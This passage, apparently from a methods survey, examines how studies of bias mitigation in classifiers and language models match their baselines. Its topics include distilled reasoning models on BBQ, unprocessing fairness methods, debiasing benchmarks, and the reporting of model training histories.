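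When Tang and colleagues distilled from probabilities, they gave each control student a placebo teacher, which was the same base model fine-tuned on documents that did not mention animals. A study of a debiased teacher could likewise use a placebo teacher given the same amount of further training on unedited text.

Shared ancestry can also be hard to establish. Tang and colleagues found that some released PolyPythias models, which were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, had not been initialised with different seeds, and they trained replacements.

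### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The same difficulties affect more recent language models. In early 2025 DeepSeek released small models it had made by fine-tuning other developers' pretrained models on reasoning generated by its large model, R1. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, tested two of them on BBQ, the question-answering test described earlier. They compared each with a model they describe as its instruction-tuned counterpart, built from the same base.

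| Model | Correct, ambiguous questions | Correct, unambiguous questions | Bias score, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82% | 79% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 90% | 95% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 93% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 32B | 95% | 97% | 0.51 |

The distilled models were more accurate on both kinds of question. The bias score is harder to interpret. By the paper's formula, it is the share of non-stereotyped answers among those that name a person, so higher is better, but Wu and colleagues treat higher scores as worse when they count the categories in which the distilled Llama model is "similar or even worse". The distilled model scored higher in one pair and lower in the other, so under either reading the table does not show that distilled reasoning generally makes bias worse.

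A score based only on wrong answers can also mislead when the number of wrong answers changes. If every wrong answer names a person, the formula implies that Llama Instruct gave a stereotyped answer to 7.9% of ambiguous questions (18% × 0.44) and the distilled version to 4.9% (10% × 0.49). The opposite reading of the score gives 10.1% and 5.1%, so the distilled model gave fewer stereotyped answers either way.

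But the cause of this difference is unclear. Both Llama models came from the same pretrained base. Meta gave one general instruction tuning, and DeepSeek trained the other on R1's reasoning. The gap between them is therefore the effect of the reasoning training minus the effect of the instruction tuning. A distilled model could look worse only because it missed instruction tuning that taught the other model not to guess about people, or look better because that tuning had made the other model more biased.

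The prompts also differed. The instruction-tuned models received detailed advice to check whether the question was ambiguous, while the DeepSeek models received a short request for an answer. For the Qwen pair, the paper calls the comparison model "Instruct" in places but links to the base version. That model's bias score was exactly 0 or 1 in six of eleven categories, perhaps because many of its wrong answers did not follow the required format. If it was the base version, instruction tuning does not confound this comparison, but one model can follow the prompt and the other may struggle to.

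Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same R1 reasoning would separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Comparing this model with the ordinary Instruct version would show the effect of training on the reasoning, and comparing it with DeepSeek's distilled version would show the effect of the earlier instruction tuning. All three models would need the same prompt. Another copy fine-tuned on R1's answers without the reasoning, like the control that Kabra and colleagues used, would show whether the reasoning itself mattered.

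*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds a clearer increase in bias. With ordinary prompts, distilled reasoning models gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time and instruction-tuned models 4.91%. With another set of prompts, the rates were 8.75% and 1.82%. Toxicity differed much less, at 20.28% and 17.72% with ordinary prompts, so a general safety check could easily have missed the increase in bias. The paper suggests that the teacher may have passed on or amplified stereotyped associations. With an instruction-tuned model as the baseline, lost or missing instruction tuning could explain the increase equally well.

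### The minimum set of models

To test an intervention applied during distillation, researchers need at least four models: the teacher, a plain student, a treated student, and a plain student that receives the treatment after distillation. The students should start from the same weights and be trained with the same teacher, text and temperature. If the intervention edits the text, the plain student should be trained on the unedited version.

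| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Treated student and plain student | The effect of the intervention during distillation |
| Plain student before and after later treatment | The effect of treating a finished student, including any further training |
| Treated student and student treated afterwards | Whether it is better to intervene during distillation or after it |
| Plain student and teacher | The combined effect of distillation and the smaller size |

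Gupta and colleagues had the first three models, but their fourth began from a different checkpoint.

Applying a bias treatment to a student after distillation usually adds training steps. Researchers can shorten that student's distillation so that its total steps match the plain student's, or use the unedited-text control described earlier. If the treatment changes the teacher, the plain student should learn from a placebo teacher.

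Testing whether distillation itself raises or lowers bias requires a fifth model, a student with the same size and starting weights that is trained on the same text without a teacher. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, comparison with this model showed that little of the loss came from distillation.

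## Re-evaluations that put many methods on a common footing

The controls above are for studies of a single new method. Researchers can also rerun many published methods under the same conditions and check whether the earlier rankings hold. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, did this for classifiers of tabular data such as census records. They argue that two errors had confounded earlier comparisons. Researchers had built the competing methods on base models of different quality, so a method could look better only because its base model was more accurate. Researchers had also compared methods that enforced fairness to different degrees.

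### Postprocessing and unprocessing

Most classifiers give each person a risk score between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" when the score passes a threshold. Postprocessing leaves the trained model alone and sets a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt choose the thresholds that give the highest accuracy while keeping the gaps in error rates within a limit r:

P(yes | group a, true outcome y) − P(yes | group b, true outcome y) ≤ r,

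for every pair of groups and both outcomes. With r = 0 this is exact equalized odds. Researchers usually applied postprocessing at r = 0, because popular software packages had no efficient method for other values. The rival methods typically left some gap, which made high accuracy easier to reach. Cruz and Hardt wrote the problem as a linear program that works for any r.

Unprocessing is roughly the reverse of postprocessing:

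1. Take a classifier that someone has trained with a fairness method.
2. Keep its risk scores and discard its threshold.
3. Choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap.
4. Compare this accuracy with that of other classifiers after the same treatment.
5. To compare the classifiers at a particular level of fairness, postprocess them all to the same r.

In the following invented example, a bank has two equally large groups of loan applicants, and half of each group would repay. Classifier A had ordinary training and classifier B had fairness training. Each pair of figures gives the percentage accepted among applicants who would repay, then among those who would not.

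| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Largest gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, postprocessed to exact equality | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 | 0 | 80.0 |
| B, as trained | 84 / 20 | 90 / 30 | 10 | 81.0 |
| A, postprocessed to a gap of 10 | 85 / 20 | 90 / 30 | 10 | 81.25 |
| A, no limit on the gap | 80 / 10 | 90 / 30 | 20 | 82.5 |
| B, unprocessed | 78 / 10 | 90 / 30 | 20 | 82.0 |

A study that postprocessed A to exact equality would compare 80.0% with 81.0% and conclude that B's method was better. At the same gap of ten points, however, A leads by 81.25% to 81.0%, because its risk scores support slightly better decisions than B's without any limit, as the last two rows show. If B had reached 83.5% after unprocessing, its lead would have come from better risk scores, and a fair study would have compared B's method with postprocessing applied to B itself.

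An unprocessed model is not quite a matched baseline, because its scores still come from the fairness training even though its thresholds are new. It may therefore differ from the model that the same run would have produced without the method. Cruz and Hardt offer some evidence that the difference is small. In their income-prediction task, the unprocessed and ordinary models overlapped in both accuracy and fairness.

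### Eleven thousand tabular models

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models for each of 11 evaluation tasks, using six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. The models covered 20 combinations of a learning algorithm with a fairness method or with none, each with 50 random choices of settings. For each task, they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness, and postprocessed it to every level of r. On separate test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the 95% confidence intervals.

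The fairness methods sometimes helped. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate unprocessed model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that such a method works by finding more accurate risk scores. Extra computation may be part of the reason, since two of the methods took ten to a hundred times as long to fit as the ordinary model, and one of them produced the most accurate model in one of the three tasks. A fair comparison should therefore also match computing time.

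The main result was predictable from an older theorem. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of the true probabilities, postprocessing them is close to optimal among all classifiers with equal error rates. Other researchers have constructed counterexamples for some losses and predictors, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. The evidence is weakest for the smallest dataset, a health survey, where the confidence intervals were wide.

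The procedure needs a score for a yes-or-no decision with a known correct answer. Cruz and Hardt's version also needs each person's group at decision time, although *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers settings without that information. A language model writing a story assigns probabilities to thousands of possible tokens at every step. The story has no single score or correct answer, and no threshold separates a stereotyped story from a fair one. A prompt such as "The nurse said" also doesn't belong to a group. Researchers therefore can't unprocess a debiased text generator to recover its base model, so they still need the untreated checkpoint or a second training run. Image classifiers do produce suitable scores, but Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data.

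### Variation between classifiers

Even with the same base algorithm and the same limit on the gap, two classifiers can differ by chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much by training 101 classifiers on random resamples of the same data. Their self-consistency score is the probability that two of these classifiers agree about a person. If B₀ of B classifiers answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes", it is

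1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The score is 1 when all 101 classifiers agree and 0.495 when they split almost evenly. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, about half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was essentially a coin toss.

As with language models trained from different seeds, chance alone can make a baseline look unfair and a treated model look fairer, and the difference can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

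Cooper and colleagues tried to remove this variation by having the 101 classifiers vote and withholding a decision when self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning that fewer than 87 of them agreed. In a second version, each voter was a set of classifiers. The table shows the gaps in error rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset and gap | Average over single classifiers | Vote of classifiers | Vote of groups of classifiers |
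|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women: false negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic: false negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white: false positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

They conclude that most benchmarks of this kind are close to fair before any fairness intervention, once researchers account for arbitrary predictions. The table supports this only in part. In the mortgage and COMPAS rows, the gap is already small in the first column, and voting widens it in three of the four comparisons. Averaging shrinks the gap. If one classifier disadvantages one group by ten points and another disadvantages the other group by ten, their average gap is zero, but a court or bank uses only one of them.

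The voting results also leave out everyone for whom the system withheld a decision. On the Adult data, the error rate for these people was close to 40%, compared with 17% for single classifiers on the whole test set. The first column therefore covers a different set of people from the other two, which is a separate confound.

Cruz and Hardt's results support the suspicion that some benchmarks contain little unfairness to remove. When they reduced the number of racial groups in their census tasks from four to two, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 in four of the five tasks and below 0.01 in two. The exception was the income task, where the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.16. A fairness method can hardly improve on a gap of 0.01, so any ranking of methods on such a task is mostly noise.

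### Tuned image classifiers

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) extends this kind of re-evaluation to images. It compares 13 methods against ordinary training on seven datasets, including faces, skin lesions and the land-bird and water-bird photographs mentioned earlier. All methods start from the same pretrained ResNet-18.

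They first tested whether starting from pretrained weights mattered, by training ordinary classifiers from pretrained and from random weights over the same range of settings. Pretraining usually raised accuracy, especially on two of the smaller datasets, but did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. They did not repeat this test with the mitigation methods, so nobody knows whether the methods would rank the same from random weights.

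Each mitigation method, like ordinary training, was allowed 100 to 200 automatic searches per dataset for the best optimiser, learning rate and other settings. The whole benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. For the baseline, Tan and colleagues chose the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. For each mitigation method, they chose the model with the smallest gap between the groups among those that beat this baseline in both. If there was none, they accepted a model that did better for the worse-off group but worse for the other. They averaged the results over five runs.

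Tuning the baseline changes how many mitigation methods appear to reduce bias. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the accuracy gap between men and women was 7.89 points when ordinary training used the Adam optimiser and 6.76 when it used plain stochastic gradient descent. Of the 13 mitigation methods, 12 had a smaller gap than the Adam baseline, but only three had a smaller gap than the gradient descent baseline.

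The overall ranking depends on the criterion. The next table compares six of the methods with ordinary training on the test data.

| Method | What it does | Datasets where both groups did better | Datasets with a smaller accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly alters training images | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Fair contrastive learning | Makes images of one class similar across groups | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
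| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the group with the highest loss | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| OxonFair | Postprocesses the finished classifier | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gap regularisation | Penalises gaps between groups during training | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that many methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, and they recommend RandAugment, which was not designed to reduce bias. RandAugment raised accuracy for both groups but slightly widened the gap between them on five of the seven datasets. Someone whose goal is equal accuracy would rank it below gap regularisation, which narrowed the gap on five datasets but never raised accuracy for both groups. Many of these differences in gap are smaller than the variation across the five runs.

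OxonFair's low position is consistent with Cruz and Hardt because the two studies used different criteria. Cruz and Hardt asked which method is most accurate at a given gap in error rates, while Tan and colleagues looked for higher accuracy in both groups, which moving a threshold rarely provides. On the two skin-lesion datasets, OxonFair raised the equalized-odds score from 86.8 and 94.9 with ordinary training to above 99 out of 100.

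The benchmark also shows why it is risky to select models by the score under study. Deep feature reweighting appeared to improve both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data used for selection, but it improved both on only two when measured on the test data.

Tan and colleagues also tested released vision-language models without training them on these tasks. Two methods that debias CLIP reduced its accuracy gap on CelebA from 15.97 points to 15.56 and 13.69. BLIP-2, with no mitigation, had a gap of 18.09 points. The choice between CLIP and BLIP-2 therefore made about as much difference to the gap (2.12 points) as the better debiasing method did (2.28 points).

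### Eight methods on seven language models

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods and four training methods on seven language models. Within each model, every method starts from the same released checkpoint, and the untreated checkpoint is the baseline. The study tested only the prompting methods on GPT-4o mini, and it did not test Safe RLHF, one of the training methods, on the two reasoning models.

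The main test uses BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer them. The score is the percentage of replies that do not give the stereotyped answer. The table shows each model's original score and how many points it gained or lost with five of the methods.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek LLM 7B | R1-distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
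| Original score | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | +0.1 | +10.4 | +2.4 | +19.8 | +10.6 | +11.1 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | +43.1 | +10.9 | +36.4 | +31.5 | +25.2 | +28.2 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | +30.4 | +11.4 | +43.0 | +8.0 | +49.4 | +41.7 |
| Training: preference pairs (DPO) | +6.2 | +4.6 | −0.9 | +6.8 | +6.8 | −4.4 |
| Training: task vector | +30.4 | +8.7 | +20.3 | +39.9 | +2.9 | −2.9 |

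The task vector method trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. It was the best of the eight methods for DeepSeek LLM but made Qwen3 slightly worse. It gained 30 points on Llama 3.1 and only three on the distilled Llama, although both come from the same pretrained base. It also damaged general ability. Llama's accuracy on a two-choice reasoning test fell from 94% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

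Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training. On a second test with longer conversations, step-by-step reasoning was the best method for all seven models. But the BBQ scoring favours any method that makes a model decline to answer. The prompt names two people and asks the model to choose one. A model that chose at random would score 50, close to most of the original scores, and one that always declined would score 100. The benchmark leaves out the BBQ questions that do have an answer, so it does not penalise a model for declining too often.

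The training methods also differ in both objective and data. Three used StereoSet examples, and Safe RLHF used a different dataset. The benchmark used fixed fine-tuning settings, whereas Tan and colleagues searched over settings for every method. It also lacks the control described earlier, a copy of each model trained further on neutral text.

### One common base or several

A shared starting point can distort a ranking. If a benchmark had used only DeepSeek LLM, the task vector method would have come first and step-by-step reasoning near the middle. On the distilled Llama alone, reasoning would have come first by a wide margin. Ganesh and Cheng (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, make the same objection to shared settings. They found that fairness scores vary greatly with the training pipeline and that most methods perform comparably once each is tuned. A method may therefore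 look better because the settings happen to suit it.

Giving up the common base would bring back the original confound, so it is better to apply every method to several bases and report the interaction between method and base, as the BiasFreeBench results allow. The size of that interaction depends on whether the effect is measured in points or as a share of stereotyped answers. Step-by-step reasoning added 30.4 points for Llama 3.1 and only 11.4 for Mistral, but Mistral had far fewer stereotyped answers to remove. The method removed a similar share of those answers from each model, 64% for Llama 3.1 and 61% for Mistral. Such rescaling cannot reconcile the task vector method's results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which have opposite signs.

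Ma, Ermakova and Fabian (2024), in *FairGridSearch*, tested nine mitigation methods on six kinds of tabular classifier, where earlier papers had mostly used one. They ran 930 combinations of method and settings on each of three datasets. With logistic regression, mitigation improved fairness on the Adult and German Credit datasets but not on COMPAS. With gradient boosting, it improved fairness on Adult and COMPAS but not on German Credit. No classifier was best in every case. But German Credit has only 1,000 records, and Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that some of these reversals could be due to chance. Repeated runs with each classifier would be needed to confirm that a method's effect depends on the classifier.

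Recent papers on new methods for language models often test them on more than one base model. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compares its method with eleven earlier ones on three models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that its training method, developed on Qwen3 8B, raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 52.3 to 81.5 with the same settings. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one model family, though two base models are too few to estimate how much its effect varies.

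Studies that start from the same checkpoint can still reach different results. *Self-Debias* also found that prompting the untreated Llama 3.1 8B to correct its own answers lowered its average score by 9.5 points. In BiasFreeBench, asking the same model to recheck its answer for bias raised its BBQ score by 30 points. The prompts and tests differed, so two studies must share more than a starting checkpoint before a reader can compare their rankings.

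## How studies report differences between their models

A reader needs the training history of both models to judge whether a study matched its baseline. Papers give parts of that history in the main text, under a table, in an appendix or in the code, and often leave some of it out.

### What the survey count says about matching

Hort and colleagues found that 254 of 308 publications on tabular classifiers, or 82%, compared a method with the original untreated model. The survey did not check whether the original model had the same data, settings and amount of tuning as the treated one, so it doesn't show how many of these comparisons were fair. These factors match automatically when a method only postprocesses a finished classifier, but they can differ when it involves retraining.

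The figure is also weak evidence about language models. Hort and colleagues, who last searched in July 2022, excluded studies that used only text or images, where the "original model" is often a checkpoint that another organisation trained. Researchers who work with tabular data usually train both classifiers themselves, from scratch and on the same public dataset, so the two rarely have different training histories.

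Two less prominent counts in the survey are more informative about matching. Of the 324 publications with experiments, only 143 stated how many times they repeated an experiment with different splits of the data. In addition, 51 publications compared their method with one not designed for fairness, for example, fairness-aware resampling with general data augmentation. Like a comparison with a model trained further on unmodified text, this can show whether the fairness component matters or whether any similar change would have had the same effect.

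### Where the details appear

A paper's main text usually names the starting models and rival methods, and sometimes explains how the researchers implemented the rivals. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports using the official code and settings for two rivals. For counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), it used anti-stereotypical examples from StereoSet as training data, whereas CDA normally swaps words in ordinary text. Readers can see from this that its "CDA" results are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

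*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) explains in a note under a table that each figure for a debiased model is an average over five seeds. The note defines the base model as the pretrained model before debiasing but doesn't give its number of runs. On one language task, BERT scored 0.62 before debiasing and 0.64 or 0.65 afterwards, and without that number a reader can't tell whether the small gain is more than chance.

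Studies often put their prompts and less favourable controls in appendices. Gupta and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that the competing fine-tuned model had a different starting point. An appendix to *Self-Debias* compares two fine-tuned models, one trained with the paper's self-correction objective and one without it. The two performed about equally well when they answered directly, and the objective helped only when the models had to correct their own answers. A reader who saw only the comparison with the untreated model could easily credit the objective with gains that ordinary fine-tuning also produced.

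A study's code can show the exact checkpoint name, the seeds and the optimiser settings, but not how another organisation trained a checkpoint that the study downloaded. Hort and colleagues found code for 192 of their 341 publications, though they had to search the web for 64 of these because the papers had no link.

Readers can sometimes detect an unreported mismatch from a paper's results. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* reports a StereoSet language modelling score of 77.46 for untreated GPT-2. In the same table, three versions of GPT-2 debiased with earlier methods score between 87.43 and 91.01. Debiasing is unlikely to raise this score by 10 to 14 points, so the figures probably come from different evaluation procedures. The paper's own three GPT-2 results may still be comparable with each other, but their ranking against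 the earlier methods is unreliable.

### A hand audit of five papers

The table below uses five papers from 2025 and 2026 to illustrate how studies report differences between their models. The papers are a convenience sample, so they don't show how common each practice is. An earlier section described the controls in two of them, the studies by Trhlik and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. The other three are new to this comparison of designs or need a closer look: the reasoning study by Kabra and colleagues, the context-aware CDA study, and a 2025 paper by Hossain, Haque and colleagues. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, the 2025 paper, tests CDA on older models.

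| Paper | Starting checkpoints | Equal training of the baseline on unmodified data | Distillation | Training runs | Same prompts or test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4; DeepSeek's distilled models as outside rivals | Partly: a control trained on answers without reasoning | Treated models learned from text by a distilled Qwen 32B | No number given | No |
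| Hossain and colleagues | Public BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, each compared with itself | No | DistilBERT, before the study | Five per treated model for bias; one released checkpoint as baseline | Yes |
| *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* | BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, each compared with itself | No | DistilBERT and Llama 3.2 1B, before the study; treated models also learned from text by Llama 3 8B | No number given | Yes, for the paper's own models |
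| Trhlik and colleagues | Random weights, in the pretraining experiments | Yes, with an extra control for corpus size | None described | Four for CDA; repeats of the baseline not described | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | TinyBERT and GPT-2, from random or trained weights; Llama 2 7B | Apparently for some comparisons; not for Llama 2 | TinyBERT's released version | One | Yes |

Even the first column can be hard to fill in. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Kabra and colleagues' list of models doesn't specify which they used. All the Llama models in their main comparison presumably started from the same version, so the omission doesn't bias that comparison, but it makes the result harder to reproduce.

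Their prompts are a bigger problem for the step-by-step baseline. The ordinary prompt told the model to reply "Not in background" if the passage did not contain the answer. The step-by-step prompt left this out and listed three possible answers instead. For models without reasoning training, the researchers scored only the first sentence of the reply. If they did the same for step-by-step replies, they would have missed any answer that came after the reasoning. That could explain why Mistral's accuracy on unambiguous questions about age fell from 80.36% to 51.25% with the step-by-step prompt. The drop is therefore poor evidence that training a model to reason works better than prompting it to.

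Kabra and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, but two of their tables allow a rough check on how stable the results are. Their main Llama model, trained only on reasoning that led to correct answers, scored 75.82% on ambiguous questions about age. In a separate experiment on the quality of the reasoning, another Llama model trained on correct reasoning scored 70.04%. The control without reasoning scored between the two, at 71.29%. The second model may have had less training data, although a model trained on a fifth of the data scored higher, at 72.45%. The advantage of reasoning-trained models over the control on these questions is therefore uncertain. On ambiguous questions about religion, both reasoning-trained models beat the control by more than 17 points.

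Context-aware CDA adds distillation to the intervention, although it is not described as such. A larger teacher model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, rewrites each swapped sentence with more context, and the smaller model trains on the result. The ordinary CDA baseline does not train on teacher-generated text. After treatment, BERT's language modelling score was 78.67 with context-aware CDA and 68.41 with ordinary CDA. The difference may come from the added context or from the larger model's fluent style. A control could have Llama rewrite the swapped sentences without adding context.

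Distillation that took place before the study is easier to miss, because the model's name doesn't always indicate it as DistilBERT's does. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, for example, partly on the output probabilities of larger Llama models, according to the company's documentation. This doesn't confound a comparison of Llama 3.2 1B with a treated copy of itself, but it would matter in a comparison with a model trained without a teacher model.

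Hossain and colleagues report seeds more fully than most of the other studies, but mainly for the debiased models. To check whether debiasing harmed accuracy on film reviews, they debiased each model ten times and fine-tuned every version on the task. The table gives only one accuracy figure for each original model. They describe the test as paired, yet most of the published p-values match those from comparing ten results with a single fixed number. Fine-tuning the original model again could have given a different accuracy, and the test does not account for this variation. Four of the nine p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, so some of these differences could be due to an unusually high or low score in the original model's run.

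### What checklists and model cards cover

Conferences already require authors to answer questions about their experiments. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has a responsible research checklist, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a similar one. The table compares how the two checklists cover the information needed to judge a baseline, using the NeurIPS guidelines as of April 2026.

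| Information | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Version of an existing model | Yes | Yes |
| Settings of the study's own training runs | Yes | Yes |
| Number or spread of runs | Error bars, and whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum | Error bars, and which source of variation they cover |
| Training details of a newly released model | Suggests a model card | Yes, through a structured template |
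| Training history of a downloaded baseline | No | No |

Neither checklist requires a study to report how its baseline model was produced. The NeurIPS checklist comes closest, with a question about code and data that covers instructions for reproducing the main results, including baselines. But for a downloaded baseline, the instructions may be one line that loads the checkpoint. A reader can then reproduce the baseline's score without learning what text it was trained on or whether it was distilled from another model.

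A model card, a short document that describes a released model, can name the model's parent and training data, but it covers only one model. The cards for a treated model and its baseline may come from different organisations and leave out different details. Neither card is likely to list the differences between the two models, so the paper should list them.

Adding a question to a checklist would help only if authors answered it properly. Both conferences accept "no" with a justification, which is sensible because authors sometimes can't obtain the information. Accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix since EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) found that 44.9% of the justifications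 for "no" in that conference's checklists were brief or empty. A table of the models' histories in the paper itself would be harder to complete with a one-word answer.

### When nobody can reproduce the original

Many developers don't publish their pretraining data, and even a published recipe may not be enough to recreate a model. Undisclosed data doesn't make a comparison unfair if the treated model and the baseline start from the same checkpoint, because both had the same pretraining. It still limits how far the result generalises, since other researchers can't tell which kinds of pretraining data the method suits.

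The problem is more serious when the treated model has a different starting point from the original. A new model trained with the original recipe is an imperfect substitute for the missing matched baseline, because it can have different biases. Tang and Jiang studied replicas of BERT and RoBERTa but did not compare them with the original checkpoints, because the teams that made the replicas had reported that they could not reproduce the originals exactly. In the RoBERTa replica, the ratio of "he" to "she" continued to fluctuate for every profession in the second half of training, after the loss had levelled off. Depending on the profession, the ratio's standard deviation over that period was 21% to 95% of its mean. A replica with the same loss as the original could therefore have a quite different bias score.

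Authors who compare mismatched models can still say which way the mismatch probably pushes the result, if they have a specific reason. Hossain and colleagues, for example, continued BERT-base's pretraining on news sentences with swapped pronouns, but had no copy trained on the unswapped sentences. For each of 60 occupations, their bias score averages the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she". It then averages the absolute values of the 60 results. The score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, which is roughly the same as a typical ratio falling from 2.4 to 1.06. Training on the original sentences would probably have taught the model how often each occupation appears with each pronoun in the news. Unless those frequencies were almost equal, the score would have stayed well above 0.08. The missing control is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, and counting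 the pronouns in the original sentences would be an easy way to check.

Yahia and colleagues found that quality filters had inconsistent effects, so a general impression that one dataset is "cleaner" is not a good enough reason.

A second untreated model can give a rough range for the effect. Let G be the reported gap between the treated model and the original, and let S be the unknown starting-point effect. The intervention effect is G − S. If S lies between s₁ and s₂, where s₁ is the smaller, the intervention effect lies between

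G − s₂ and G − s₁.

Suppose that the original model scores 64, the treated model 58, and a second untreated model, trained on text similar to the treated model's, 61. If the missing matched baseline would have scored between 61 and 64, then S is between −3 and 0, and the intervention lowered the score by 3 to 6 points. This range depends on the assumption about the missing baseline. In the first invented case near the start, the original and treated models also scored 64 and 58, but the matched baseline scored 60, so the true reduction was 2 points, outside this range. Authors should explain why they expect the second model to be a good guide to the matched baseline, and widen the range to allow for variation between seeds. The range may also include zero, as it would for the FairBERTa age score, where the estimated effect had opposite signs under the two available baselines.

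If authors can't defend either a direction or a range, they can make a narrower claim. They need a matched baseline to claim that their method reduces bias, but not to claim that their model has a lower bias score than the public DistilBERT.

### A compact reporting table

Authors could report most of this information in a table with one column per model. The example below describes Hossain and colleagues' comparison for BERT-base and the pronouns "he" and "she".

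| Field | Treated model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | New weights, trained from bert-base-uncased | bert-base-uncased, as released |
| Parent models | bert-base-uncased | None; pretrained from random weights |
| Tokens seen | BERT's pretraining, then 200 passes through about 6,500 or 6,800 news sentences | BERT's pretraining only |
| Distillation | None | None |
| Optimiser state | New AdamW optimiser; learning rate falls from 0.00002 to zero | No further training |
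| Runs | Five seeds, all from one pretrained checkpoint | One released checkpoint |
| Known mismatches | Extra training on news text, with swapped pronouns | No copy trained on the unswapped news text |

Filling in the table can expose errors as well as mismatches. The paper gives the number of news sentences as 6,848 but also as twice 3,242, which is 6,484. A token count would be more useful than either figure because sentences vary in length. That count should include repeated passes, since 200 passes through a small corpus can change a model far more than a single pass.

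The entry for the exact checkpoint should include a version number or training step where one exists, to avoid the confusion described earlier for OLMo 2 1B. The entry for parent models should trace the model back to its random initialization if possible and include any teacher. Authors should report the number of runs separately for pretraining, the intervention and evaluation.

Some entries will have to be "unknown", particularly for models whose developers don't publish their data. Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a blank, which could mean that the model wasn't distilled, that the authors didn't check, or that the developer never disclosed whether it was.
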